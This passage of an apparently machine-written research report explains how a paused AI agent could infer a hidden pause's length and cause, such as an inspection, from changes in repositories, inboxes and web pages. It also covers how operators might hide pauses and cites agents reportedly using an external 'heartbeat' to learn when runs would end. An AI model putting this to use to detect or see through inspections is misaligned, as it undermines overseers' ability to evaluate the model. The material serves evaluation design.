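Other agents can keep working while one is paused if its work is separate from theirs. Cursor's browser project came close to this arrangement. According to Lin, each worker had its own copy of the repository, did not communicate with other workers and submitted a single report at the end of its task. A worker paused halfway through its task would see none of the others' progress until it had to combine its work with theirs.

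During a 43-hour pause, 19 teammates making two commits an hour each add more than 1,600 commits, and the agent sees them all at once when it resumes. The operator can avoid this by waiting for the agent to finish its task and starting the next one in a new session. In Carlini's project, every session began in a fresh container with no memory of the last, so the agent had only notes left in the files to compare with the present state. But this doesn't help an operator who needs to resume the same conversation.

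Separation also makes the work less efficient. The old SQLite run ended up with three SQL packages because planning agents duplicated one another's work. Some tasks are hard to divide. When Carlini's 16 agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He had to build a new test system before they could work on different files. Sumner's disk was too small to give each agent its own copy of the code, so groups of 16 shared four copies.

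### Handing over work at fixed times

A compromise is to let agents exchange work only at set times, such as every six hours. If an agent pauses for two hours between exchanges, it sees no new work when it resumes, but it can still discover the pause at the next exchange. In the example with test files, the peer will have finished 12 and the agent only eight, which suggests a pause of two hours, with an error of about 1.1 hours.

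Even when nobody is paused, the delay between exchanges leaves agents working from outdated copies. If they exchange work every six hours, their copies are three hours old on average. In a team of 20 making two commits an hour each, a three-hour-old copy lacks about 115 of the others' commits, so agents discover conflicts late.

To hide the agent's shortfall as well, the operator could run each exchange only when every agent has finished 12 files. The others would then wait for the slowest. If the totals vary roughly as a normal distribution, the slowest of 20 agents takes about 7.6 hours instead of six, so the team is idle for a fifth of the time. Exchanging after every file would raise the idle share to almost half. A two-hour pause can add up to two hours more, so this approach wastes nearly as much time as stopping everyone. Cursor abandoned an early design partly because the slowest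 worker held up the rest. It also dropped a single agent that checked all incoming work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

### Human colleagues

None of these remedies works well when people are on the team. An operator can stop twenty agents, but a human colleague will go on reviewing code, changing priorities and making decisions. Giving the agent separate work doesn't help if the colleague has to approve it, and people won't save every remark for a scheduled exchange.

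A colleague can also tell the agent directly what it would otherwise have to estimate from a change rate and a baseline. "Welcome back" indicates a pause, "we went ahead without you on Wednesday" gives a day, and "sorry you were down for two days" gives the length. The agent should still check such remarks against other evidence, since people misremember and may be talking about a different delay.

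The remark may be addressed to someone other than the agent. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends that people and agents work in the same threads, and that teams keep their discussions, documents and meeting notes where agents can search them. An agent could then find a note that the release had slipped because "the agent was offline until Thursday". The guide also describes a team whose agents compile a weekly report of lessons and missteps. An agent preparing that report would have good reason to read about the week it had partly missed.

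Asking everyone to keep quiet about the pause is unreliable in all but the smallest teams. If ten colleagues each have a 10% chance of mentioning it in writing, the chance that at least one will is 65%. To reduce that to 10%, each colleague's chance would have to be about 1%. The operator could ask people to discuss the pause only in private messages, which, according to the guide, agents cannot use as context. But if people also move other decisions into private messages, the agent loses information it needs for its work.

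Conversation can also reveal the reason for a pause, which progress on a task rarely does. A peer's 86 extra files suggest that about 43 hours passed, but either a hardware failure or an inspection could have caused the pause. If a collaborator asks "How did the inspection go?", the agent learns that it was inspected. This spoils the comparison of its behaviour before and after the pause, even if it never works out how long the pause lasted.

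## Combining many sources into one estimate

An agent that resumes work can usually read several drift sources, and each gives a slightly different estimate of the gap. When the coding agent returns on Thursday, it finds eight commits by other people in a repository that averages four a day, thirteen questions in an inbox that averages seven a day, and one edit to a design document that its colleagues edit every other day on average. Separately, these give estimates of 48, 45 and 48 hours, with errors of about 16, 12 and 46 hours. Combining the three gives a better estimate than using any one alone.

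### Adding up the changes

Suppose source i changes at rate λᵢ and the agent finds Nᵢ changes. Under the Poisson model, the probability of that count is proportional to T^(Nᵢ) × e^(−λᵢT), leaving out factors that don't depend on the gap T. For independent sources the probabilities multiply. The *likelihood*, which is the probability of everything the agent found if the gap was T, is therefore proportional to T^(ΣN) × e^(−TΣλ), where Σ means the sum over all sources. It is highest where ΣN/T = Σλ, so

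estimated gap = total changes/total rate = ΣN/Σλ

relative error = 1/√(TΣλ)

Dividing the coding agent's 22 changes by the total rate of 11.5 a day gives an estimate of 46 hours, with an error of just under 10 hours. Microbiologists combine counts in the same way. *Evidence of ESBL plasmid transfer and selective persistence*, a study of bacteria in a model of the chicken gut, estimates the concentration in a sample by dividing the total number of colonies on several plates by the total volume spread on them.

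Dividing total changes by total rate is better than averaging the three estimates, because it weights each source by its rate. The simple average has an error of about 17 hours, which is worse than the inbox alone, because it gives the document's single edit as much weight as thirteen questions.

Sources that change often contribute most to the accuracy of the combined estimate. Suppose an agent can read a chat room with 100 messages a day and 100 web pages that each change once a month. For a two-day gap, the chat room alone gives an error of 7.1%, and adding all 100 pages reduces it to 7.0%.

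A fast source should get less weight if its changes come in bursts. A source with λ changes a day and a dispersion factor of φ provides only λ/φ independent changes a day, so a repository with ten commits a day and a φ of 11 provides less than one. The agent should divide each source's count and rate by its φ before adding up the counts and the rates separately.

### Yes/no checks on sources with different rates

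When sources change at different rates, the logarithm formula for yes/no checks no longer applies, and the agent has to go back to the likelihood. This is the product of e^(−λT) for each unchanged page and 1 − e^(−λT) for each changed one. Finding the T that makes it largest gives the condition

sum of λ/(e^(λT) − 1) over the changed pages = sum of λ over the unchanged pages

The left side falls as T grows, so only one T satisfies the equation. No formula gives T directly, but trying a few values is enough to find it. Avrachenkov and colleagues object that a crawler using this method has to redo the whole calculation after every visit. This matters little for an agent that needs only one estimate after a pause.

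Food laboratories have solved the same equation for about a century. To measure a low concentration of bacteria, a technician puts different amounts of a sample into tubes and records which tubes show growth. The estimate, called the "most probable number", is the concentration that makes those results most likely. The amount in each tube corresponds to a page's change rate, and the concentration to the length of the gap. *Bacteriological Analytical Manual Appendix 2* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2023) gives the equation and several shortcuts.

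Suppose an agent checks sixty pages and finds that 33 have changed:

| Group | Average time between changes | λ per day | Pages | Changed | Estimate from this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 day | 1 | 20 | 18 | 2.3 days |
| Medium | 4 days | 0.25 | 20 | 11 | 3.2 days |
| Slow | 20 days | 0.05 | 20 | 4 | 4.5 days |

The agent can combine them as follows:

1. Add the rates of the unchanged pages. Two fast, nine medium and sixteen slow pages give 2 + 2.25 + 0.8 = 5.05.
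2. Make a first guess. The FDA manual includes a formula by Thomas (1942), which here becomes the number of changed pages divided by √(total rate of all pages × total rate of unchanged pages). That is 33/√(26 × 5.05), or 2.88 days.
3. Work out the left side for that guess: 18 × 1/(e^2.88 − 1) + 11 × 0.25/(e^0.72 − 1) + 4 × 0.05/(e^0.144 − 1) = 4.97. This is less than 5.05, so the guess is slightly too long.
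4. Try shorter gaps. The left side is 5.21 at 2.8 days and 5.06 at 2.85 days, which is close enough.

The estimated gap is 2.85 days, or about 68 hours.

### How much each page adds

The *information* in a source is one divided by the variance of the estimate it would give, and the information from independent sources adds up. For a yes/no check it follows from two quantities. If the gap were slightly longer, the probability of a change would rise by λe^(−λT) per unit of time. The result of a single check has a variance of (1 − e^(−λT))e^(−λT). Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the variance gives

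information per page = λ²e^(−λT)/(1 − e^(−λT))

At 2.85 days, the statistical information from one page is 0.061 for a fast page, 0.060 for a medium page and 0.016 for a slow one. Twenty pages of each type give a total of 2.76, so the standard error is 1/√2.76 = 0.60 days, or 14 hours. The FDA's method, which calculates the range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 95% range of about 1.9 to 4.3 days. Full counts from the same sixty pages would reduce the standard error from 21% to 12% of the estimate.

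An agent can combine both kinds of evidence. A source with a full count adds λ/T to the total information. Adding an inbox that receives seven questions a day to the sixty pages would reduce the error from 14 hours to about 10.5.

Fast sources do not always dominate yes/no checks, because a page that has almost certainly changed provides almost no information. The table shows how the contributions of the same sixty pages depend on the gap:

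| Gap | Fast pages | Medium pages | Slow pages | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 75% | 21% | 4% | 41% |
| 3 days | 42% | 45% | 12% | 21% |
| 3 weeks | 0% | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| 2 months | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know how long it was stopped should check pages that change at a wide range of rates. *Calibration-free assays on standard real-time PCR devices*, which compares ways of measuring DNA, finds that compartments whose volumes form a geometric sequence give constant precision over a wide range of concentrations. The number of compartments needed grows only with the logarithm of that range.

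The same design works for pages. Suppose an agent has six groups of twenty pages. Pages in the first group change every hour on average, and the average interval is four times longer in each successive group, reaching about 43 days in the sixth. These 120 pages can measure any gap from an hour to a month with an error of 20 to 24%. Two slower groups of twenty would extend the range to over a year.

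Having several groups also lets the agent check its rates. *MPN* (Ferguson and Ihrie, 2026), a guide to software for these calculations, describes a "rarity index", which is the probability of the actual results divided by the probability of the most likely results, assuming the estimate is correct. In its example, one of three tubes shows growth at each of 10 g, 1 g and 0.1 g. The estimate is 0.11 bacteria per gram. At that concentration the 0.1 g tubes should hardly ever show growth, so the index is only 0.006. The index for the sixty pages is 0.33, which is unremarkable. A very low value would suggest that some of the agent's rates were wrong or that a cache had returned old copies of the pages in one group.

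### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The calculations above treat the rates as correct. If the agent's mistakes about them are independent, some rates will be too high and others too low, and the mistakes will mostly cancel. With 100 pages that change equally often, each with a rate uncertain by 50%, the total rate is uncertain by only 5%.

Mistakes in the rates cancel less well when one source supplies most of the changes. Suppose a chat room adds 200 messages during the gap, ten smaller sources add ten changes each, and every rate is uncertain by 30%. The chat room supplies two-thirds of the changes, so a mistake in its rate has a large effect, and the pooled estimate has an error of 21%. If the agent instead weights each source's estimate by one over its variance, including the uncertainty in the rate, the chat room gets a sixth of the total weight and the error falls to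 13%.

A *shared error* is a mistake in the assumed rates that affects many sources in the same direction. If every source changes 20% faster than the agent assumes, it will find 20% more changes than it should everywhere and overestimate the gap by 20%, no matter how many sources it reads. Writing σ for the shared error,

relative variance ≈ 1/(TΣλ) + σ²

| Expected changes | No shared error | 5% shared error | 20% shared error |
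|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 37% |
| 100 | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 5.1% | 20.0% |

With a 20% shared error, adding sources barely helps beyond 1,000 expected changes. Ten times as many sources would reduce the total error only from 20.2% to 20.0%. The two parts of the error are equal at 1/σ² expected changes, which is 25 here. Beyond that point, the agent would gain more from better rates than from more sources.

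No one seems to have measured how large the shared error would be for an agent's usual sources, but some causes are easy to foresee. On a public holiday, commits, emails and document edits all slow down together. If activity halves, the agent will estimate half the true gap from each source. A major news event has the opposite effect, because news sites, wiki articles and discussion forums all change faster than usual. General growth, such as the rise in commits across GitHub, makes every old rate too low. Shared automation can also change hundreds of pages at once, such as when a company's software rebuilds all its documentation for a new release.

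Sources that copy one another cause a different problem, because their rates may be correct but their changes aren't separate events. Suppose a news agency publishes five stories a day and 200 local sites repost each one. In two days the agent can expect to see 2,000 changes, which would imply an error of 2% if they were independent. Those changes come from only ten stories, so the error is 32%. Reading another 200 sites that carry the same stories would not reduce it.

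The size of a shared error also depends on the length of the gap. A one-day holiday can ruin the estimate of a one-day gap, but it removes only one of about 22 working days from a month. Growth causes more error over long gaps because the rates have more time to go out of date.

### Dating by genetic change

Biologists who date the common ancestors of species have studied the same limit in detail. After two species separate, their DNA slowly accumulates different changes. The *molecular clock* is the principle that these changes build up at a roughly constant rate. If biologists know the rate, they can use the number of differences to estimate how long ago the species separated.

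DNA differences alone give only the rate of change multiplied by the time. The same number of differences could come from fast change over a short period or slow change over a long one, just as forty commits could come from four days at ten a day or eight days at five. Biologists separate rate from time with calibrations, usually fossils of roughly known age.

Extra DNA is therefore of limited value. Yang and Rannala showed with their *infinite-sites theory* that even unlimited DNA leaves an error that the calibrations determine, whereas more data can ordinarily make an estimate as precise as a researcher likes. *Species Divergence Time Inference*, Rannala's summary of his work on the subject, describes how the two later extended the theory to clocks whose rates vary between species.

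Zhu, Dos Reis and Yang (2014), in *Characterization of the Uncertainty of Divergence Time Estimation under Relaxed Molecular Clock*, tested how quickly the estimates approach this limit. They simulated two species that separated 100 million years ago, with a calibration that placed the date between 81 and 121 million years. Ten genes of 1,000 DNA letters each gave a 95% range 28.6 million years wide. A thousand times as much DNA (a thousand genes of 10,000 letters each) narrowed it to 27.8 million years. Unlimited DNA would still leave a range from 87 to 115 million years.

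Their explanation uses a simple model that also fits the agent. Let v₁ be the variance of what the researcher believed about the time beforehand, and v₂ the variance for the average rate. With unlimited data, the variance of the estimated time is

v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂)

The model adds the two unknowns instead of multiplying them, but the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the v's can stand for relative variances. In the simulation, time and rate were each uncertain by about 10% beforehand, so half the original variance remained. If an agent has no other information about the gap, v₁ is very large and the result is v₂, the variance of the shared error. If the agent already knew the gap to within 20% from separate evidence, and its shared error was also 20%, the limit would fall to 14%.

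The remaining error is a percentage of the elapsed time, so it grows with the length of the gap. *Using Phylogenomic Data to Explore the Effects of Relaxed Clocks*, a study of 372 primate species, explains that with unlimited DNA, a plot of each date's uncertainty against its age would form a straight line. For the agent, a 20% shared error means about five hours on a one-day gap and six days on a one-month gap.

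Mistaking a shared error for many independent ones can produce a precise but wrong answer. *The Impact of the Rate Prior on Bayesian Estimation of Divergence Times* (dos Reis, Zhu and Yang, 2014) demonstrates this with the separation of humans and chimpanzees, which fossils place between 5.7 and 10 million years ago. Common dating programs treated each gene's rate as independent, which left almost no uncertainty about the average rate across 300 genes. Starting with rates ten times too fast gave a date of 3.3 million years ago (95% range 2.9 to 3.6), while rates ten times too slow gave 26.4 million (24.7 to 28.2).

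They instead gave the average rate its own uncertainty and then divided that rate among the genes. In a simulation with 100 genes and a true age of 100 million years, the old method gave 19 or 377 million years when the assumed rate was wrong, and the new one gave 98 or 116 million. An agent should likewise include one uncertain factor that multiplies all its rates and a separate uncertainty for each source.

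The parallel has limits, and several of them favour the agent. An agent can measure how fast a repository changed last week, whereas nobody measured the mutation rate of early apes while they were alive. In this respect the agent's sources are more like fast-evolving viruses, which researchers collect repeatedly during an outbreak. Ivanov, Fosse and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of Bayesian Estimates of Divergence Times in Measurably Evolving Populations* that samples with known dates allow researchers to separate rate from time, so the error would disappear with unlimited data. For real datasets, the smallest expected errors were still about two weeks for influenza samples collected over less than a year, and 176 years for hepatitis B samples spanning more than 10,000 years.

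Unlike mutation rates, editing rates drop at Christmas. An agent can measure the rate from before the pause, but the gap itself may have been unusually busy or quiet. Even a perfect baseline therefore leaves some error shared across sources.

### What reduces the shared error

One reliable date improves the estimate more than thousands of undated changes. If a reliably dated message arrived 40 hours into a 44-hour gap, only the last four hours have to be estimated from drift, so a 20% shared error contributes 48 minutes instead of nearly nine hours. Ivanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in viruses, where the uncertainty about an event depends on its distance from the nearest dated sample rather than how long ago it happened.

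The agent shouldn't treat even a good date as certain. According to Rannala's summary, DNA data can correct a poor calibration under "soft" limits, which allow a small chance that the calibration is wrong, but not under hard limits. An agent that gives each date a small chance of being false could likewise reject a date that contradicts all its other evidence.

A baseline period just before the gap also helps. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* (2020) assumes that a page's rate is approximately constant only for short periods. A short baseline has a larger random error, but pooling sources makes up for this. If an agent's sources add up to 500 changes a day, one day is enough to estimate the total rate to within 4.5%. If the agent has some idea which days of the week the gap covered, it is better to use the same days for the baseline.

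The agent's earlier visits don't have to be evenly spaced. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* estimates rates from page copies archived at irregular intervals, using the same kind of likelihood with the intervals known and the rate unknown. Irregular visits can be an advantage. Li and colleagues point out that if a page changes once a day and a crawler visits every second day, always just after a change, its visits don't show whether the page changes daily, twice a day or every other day.

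Combining sources whose changes have unrelated causes reduces the error that remains. For example, an agent could combine its colleagues' emails, news from a country with different holidays, river levels that staff post after heavy rain, and the work of a team of AI agents. If each group has an independent 20% shared error, averaging the four estimates reduces the limit to 10%. The agent should average the groups' estimates instead of pooling all their changes. If one group had ten times as many changes as each other group, pooling would give it most of the weight and leave a limit of almost 16%.

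Zhu and colleagues give an example of this advantage. They analysed 7,947 primate genes as a single block, with the same rate variation for all of them. The resulting dates were less precise than those from ten randomly chosen genes that each had their own rate variation, although the ten genes contained only about 0.13% of the data.

### The cost of reading many sources

Reading a thousand pages at one a second takes 17 minutes, which is longer than some pauses. Servers also limit how many pages a visitor can fetch in a short time, and Avrachenkov and colleagues include this limit in their account of crawling. The sources keep changing while the agent reads, and the agent will have last read each one at a different time before the pause.

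The agent can correct for this by subtracting the changes it expects from its own working time. If wᵢ is the working time between its two looks at source i, then

estimated pause = (ΣN − Σλw)/Σλ

This removes the bias but not the random variation. Suppose 1,000 pages each change once a day on average, and the agent works for two hours between its checks of each page. It expects about 83 changes in that time, with a standard deviation of about nine. A ten-minute pause adds only about seven more, so the agent would have little chance of noticing it unless it read the pages just before and just after the pause.

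Each request can also leave a record in the server's log and in the agent's own history of tool calls. An operator would probably notice if a coding agent fetched a thousand unrelated pages after resuming, but an agent has little reason to do so. With a 20% shared error, 100 changes give an error of 22%, and a single request for a busy repository's history might show that many. That request would look like ordinary work, so an operator can't conclude from a short list of requests that the agent has no idea how long it was stopped.

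### Errors for ten minutes, a day and a month

The table gives approximate errors under these assumptions:

- Changes are independent and arrive at a constant rate, day and night.
- The agent looks at every source just before and just after the pause.
- All rates have a shared error of 20%, and the agent knows them exactly apart from that.
- The 120 pages are the six groups described earlier, with average intervals from one hour to 43 days.
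- The dates are correct, and the agent adds the average delay of 1/λ to the newest one.

Most of these errors would be larger if changes came in bursts or slowed at night and on holidays. A source with ten changes a day has a 93% chance of showing no change during a ten-minute gap, so its newest date is no use for estimating a gap that short.

| Evidence | Ten minutes | A day | A month |
|---|---|---|---|
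| Count, 10 changes a day | 380% (38 minutes) | 37% (9 hours) | 21% (6 days) |
| Yes/no checks on 120 pages | 53% (5 minutes) | 29% (7 hours) | 30% (9 days) |
| Pooled count, 1,000 changes a day | 43% (4 minutes) | 20% (5 hours) | 20% (6 days) |
| Pooled count, 10,000 changes a day | 23% (2 minutes) | 20% (5 hours) | 20% (6 days) |
| Newest date, 10 changes a day | No use | 10% (2.4 hours) | 0.3% (2.4 hours) |
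| Newest date, 1,000 changes a day | 14% (1.4 minutes) | 0.1% (1.4 minutes) | 0.003% (1.4 minutes) |

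## What AI agents have been measured to do with clues about time

The errors in the last table are for an agent that collects the changes and does the arithmetic correctly. A real agent may do much worse, because it has to look for the clues, interpret them and then change its plans. Researchers have tested how well agents read a date, estimate a duration without one, and act on the answer. These seem to be separate abilities, because agents that did one well often did another badly. The tests used finished tasks, dated conversations and changing websites. The researchers did not hide a pause from an agent and ask it to infer the length from drift, so applying their results to a paused agent is an inference.

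### Estimating the length of a finished run

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko let three agents finish 23 tasks with no time limit, then asked each agent how many minutes its run had taken. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two OpenAI models running in Codex, and Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model running in Claude Code. Ten tasks involved reproducing published research, ten were graduate-level science questions and three were jobs at a command line. Each agent answered twice under each of five conditions, which removed information about time in stages:

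1. The agent continued a copy of its finished session, with its usual tools and an extra one that reported the elapsed time.
2. The agent lost the extra tool.
3. The agent lost all its tools but kept the session.
4. The model received a reconstructed transcript in place of the session.
5. The researchers removed timestamps and other explicit clues from the transcript, along with the model's encrypted reasoning.

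With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. Disabling the usual tools or switching to a transcript made little difference, but removing the clues did. The table gives the typical factor by which estimates missed the true time. (The figures for Fable and Astra with clues are worked out from the reported increases.)

| Agent | With clues | Without clues | Without clues, leaving out the science questions |
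|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.07 | 5.38 | 1.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | About 1.4 | About 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Just over 1 | About 2.6 | 1.4 |

At a factor of 5.38, an agent would report a ten-minute run as about two minutes or about 54. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from the science questions, as the last column shows. An agent answering a question does little except think, so a transcript without the reasoning probably contains almost nothing that could be used to estimate the time. If so, the loss of the timestamps explains only part of the increase.

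Astra also declined at first to give a number in 29 of its 46 answers without clues, compared with 8 for Fable and none for Sol. The researchers then asked again for a best estimate. Sol had the largest error.

Every transcript the researchers examined contained evidence of time. The evidence included dated file listings, git logs, build logs and test reports such as "Finished in 2.34s". Many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Comparing the dates in an early and a late file listing would work just as well across a pause.

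These agents had a reason to search because someone had asked them for a duration, but other agents may look for timing information unprompted. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues (2026), which reported that agents, believed to be from internal OpenAI runs, used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end.

The length of a transcript can indicate how long an agent ran, even without dates. In a preliminary study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, mostly with earlier models, the number of visible events had a correlation with runtime of 0.91 and 0.52 respectively, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The agents' own estimates of runtime had slightly lower correlations, 0.86 and 0.48. Counting visible events resembles the count estimate, except that the events are the agent's own and stop when it stops. The coding agent's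 transcript would therefore reflect its 70 minutes of work and miss the 43-hour pause.

To estimate the length of a gap from a teammate's finished task, an agent also has to know how long such tasks take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the same three agents to forecast their own runtimes on 222 tasks. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too long. Sol's forecasts were on average about three times the actual runtime, so if it judged a teammate's work the same way, it would infer from a finished six-hour conversion that about 18 hours had passed.

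### Reading the date and acting on it

Su and colleagues tested whether models adjust their advice when a user returns to a conversation after a break. They wrote synthetic conversations in Chinese, each with a booking for an event such as a visa interview or a thesis defence. The user later asks how to plan the evening, either before the event, 30 days after it, or 120 days after it. Only the date of the question changes between versions. They collected 940 responses from five models and used another AI model to judge them.

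Most of the models checked the date when they needed it. When the question gave no date, the four models that show their reasoning called a simulated clock in 157 of 168 cases, compared with 30 of 168 when the question included the date. The fifth model called the clock once in 42 cases.

Among responses written after the event date, 42 of the 92 in which the model had called the clock still treated the event as upcoming. In 116 of 346 responses, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare.

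More explicit information reduced these errors. Putting the current date in the question cut the number of answers that treated the event as upcoming from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Stating that the event date had passed cut it from 73 to zero in 123 pairs. The models could do the date arithmetic in a separate test, so their difficulty was in applying the result to an old plan.

Models did not make the mistake less often after longer breaks. When the researchers inserted a clock reading before the answer, 18 of 93 responses treated the event as upcoming after a 30-day break, and 30 of 93 did after a 120-day break. Error rates also differed greatly between models, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any particular agent. After calling the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 cases, while the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21.

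A clock reading can also mislead an agent that has no earlier reading to compare it with. In one run, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds. Fable thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then counted from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. A resumed agent that first checks the clock after the pause could likewise treat that moment as the start.

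Acting on a known duration is easier to teach. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose actions such as refreshing stored data that had expired. The system fed the elapsed seconds into the model's internal calculations, outside the text. The model chose correctly 93% of the time with the right duration and 55% of the time with none. When the researchers shuffled the durations between examples, accuracy fell to 33%, because the model acted on the wrong ones. An agent trained this way would respond well if its software reported the length of a pause correctly, but it would also act on a false report. The researchers explicitly do not claim that their model can track time by itself.

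### Checking again and noticing changes

An agent that never rereads a source cannot notice that the source has drifted. Cheng and colleagues tested whether 18 models would check information again or answer from the result of an earlier check. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long delay before the last question, and people were asked which choice they preferred. The score is the average of a model's agreement rate when people wanted a new check and its agreement rate when they did not, so guessing scores 50%.

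The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with them. Timestamps made most models check more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. Models also checked more in longer conversations, and the researchers suggest that the models used the number of messages as a rough measure of how old the information was. A pause adds no messages, so an agent that did this would treat a five-week pause much like a five-second one.

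The models in that study are older than Sol, Astra and Fable. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect on them, while detailed examples helped a few advanced ones. Further training on similar cases improved every model that received it, so the weakness may not last.

In newer tests, agents still rely on old information. *LiveGeo* (2026) describes geographic tasks in a simulated world that changes as the agent works. In about a third of the runs where the agent already held information affected by a change, it never rechecked that information. Even when agents received every necessary update, they succeeded less often than in an unchanging world, so finding the changes was only part of the difficulty.

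In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explored environments whose rules changed. They gave the same assessment before and after the change in 36.3% of the relevant episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%.

Agents do better when someone tells them what to watch for. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten simulated websites, including an inbox and a code-hosting site, where scripted events happen regardless of what the agent does. The agent has to notice a particular event, such as a new job advertisement that mentions a certain skill, and sometimes respond to it. Across three models and two methods of waiting, agents completed 46% to 75% of the 100 tasks.

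In *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, about half the tasks with a real event require the agent to remember how things stood at the start. For example, "tell me when this post gets 100 more likes" requires comparing the current count with the starting one, whereas "tell me when it has 100 likes" requires only the current count. Estimating a gap from drift also requires comparison with an earlier state. The paper reports that GPT-4o and a small Qwen model did noticeably worse on tasks that required such comparisons, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better. A recent model can therefore compare a page with an earlier state, at least over ten minutes and when its instructions call for it.

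In another 20 tasks, the event never happens and the agent should keep watching until the end. GPT-5.4 passed 70% of these when it could wait only by sleeping for a chosen time. It often gave up early and reported that it had found nothing. With a tool that woke it when the page changed, it gave up far less often.

### A direct test of a hidden pause

There appears to be no published test in which researchers pause an agent without telling it, let its surroundings drift, and measure what it infers about the elapsed time. The closest study, *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), found that robots' control software overestimated how much of a task was done after an interval in which nothing happened. The demonstrations used for training contained almost no idle time, so the software could learn to use elapsed time as a measure of progress. In those demonstrations, elapsed time alone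 gave the correct number of finished repetitions 89% of the time on one task and 80% on another. A paused agent would instead have to infer the elapsed time from the changes it can see.

A direct test could use a simulated workplace like SentinelBench's, with a repository, an inbox, a shared folder and some web pages. The agent would work there for an hour, and the researchers would save the session. They would then resume separate copies after simulated pauses of zero minutes, ten minutes, two hours, a day, a week and a month. Because the time is simulated, the workplace could jump ahead a month without anyone waiting. The machine's clock would stay hidden from the agent throughout.

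The researchers would repeat this with different sources moving:

| Sources left moving | What the result would indicate |
|---|---|
| None | Whether something other than drift, such as a missing process, reveals the pause |
| Repository, without dates | How well the agent estimates from commits |
| Inbox, without dates | How well it estimates from messages |
| All four, without dates | Whether it gains from combining sources |
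| All four, with dates | Whether it finds and uses the newest date |

Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that their event timings are artificial. A pause test should replay changes recorded from real repositories and inboxes, including their bursts and quiet weekends. The agent also needs about a month of earlier history as a baseline. Limiting how much the agent can read would keep the test realistic. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a budget that lets agents verify and correct what they know after a silent change but limits how much they can rediscover by exhaustive search.

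Half the copies would receive an ordinary work request that does not mention time, and the other half a direct question, such as how long ago they last read the repository. The copies have to be separate because the question itself would make an agent suspicious. With 20 copies for every combination of pause length, sources and request, testing one agent would take 1,200 resumptions. A detection rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points in each combination.

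For the ordinary requests, the researchers would record whether the agent mentions a gap in its reasoning, mentions one in its answer, or rereads changed files before relying on them. Su and colleagues found that reasoning and answers often disagree, so the two need separate scores. The copies with no pause would show when the agent suspects a pause that didn't happen. If the researchers averaged the share of correct results with a pause and the share without one, as Cheng and colleagues did for rechecking, an agent that always suspects a pause would score only 50%.

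When asked directly how long the gap was, the agent would give an estimate and a 90% range, or decline to answer. Its score would be the factor by which its estimates typically miss, compared with the same factor for the best statistical estimate from the same changes. For a repository with ten independent commits a day, an estimate based on the number of commits typically misses by a factor of about 1.3 after a day and 1.1 after a week. An agent that missed a week by a factor of 2.6 would be failing to use most of the evidence. The ranges would show whether the agent judged its own uncertainty correctly.

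The score should also measure whether longer pauses produce longer estimates. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast about an hour and a half for most programming tasks, however long the tasks took. Opus looked accurate on average because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, which made its similar forecasts about four times too long.

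## Which sources an operator can hold still

An agent can estimate the length of a gap only from sources that changed during it. An operator who wants to hide a pause could therefore try to *hold a source still*, which means showing the agent the source as it was when the pause began. How practical this is depends mostly on who controls the source. The methods come from research on computer systems, web archives and tests of AI models that does not deal with hiding a pause, so applying it here is an inference.

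### Who controls each source

The agent's own disk and logs are the easiest to hold still. If nobody else uses the machine, the operator can stop it. The machine's clock has to stop too, or the log's timestamps will show the gap. It is also best to stop the machine between tasks. OpenAI's guide warns that a disconnection mid-turn can make a tool fail, and that reconnecting does not restart an interrupted command.

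If an inspector needs to open or change files, the operator can take a snapshot of the disk and give the inspector a copy. *Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab* (Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) explains how this works in Emulab, a testbed where researchers run experiments on networks of computers. The software keeps a fixed base copy of each disk and stores later changes separately, so a snapshot saves only the changes. In a test with 275 MB of new data, saving took 60 seconds and restoring took about 35.

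An organisation's repositories, folders and mail are harder to hold still, because other people need to keep using them. The operator can't freeze the team's repository for two days, but can give the agent a copy that ends at the last commit before the pause. *SWE-Time* (2026), a test of how well agents understand a project's history, uses copies like this, each ending at a chosen date and keeping the original commit identifiers. A paused agent's conversation may contain identifiers it read before the pause. If the operator replaced the history with a single new commit, the agent could easily notice that those identifiers no longer worked.

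The operator can have the mail server accept messages but delay their delivery. The operator does not control the public web, so they can only block it or show the agent recorded pages.

| Source | Who controls it | How to hold it still | Cost to other people | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's disk and logs | The operator | Stop the machine and its clock | None, if only the agent uses it | Failed commands, broken connections |
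| Repositories | The organisation | Copy that ends at a fixed commit | Someone has to merge work based on old code | Later commits left in the copy, new library versions |
| Shared folders | The organisation | Snapshot of the folder | Someone has to reconcile two versions of edited files | New dates on copied files |
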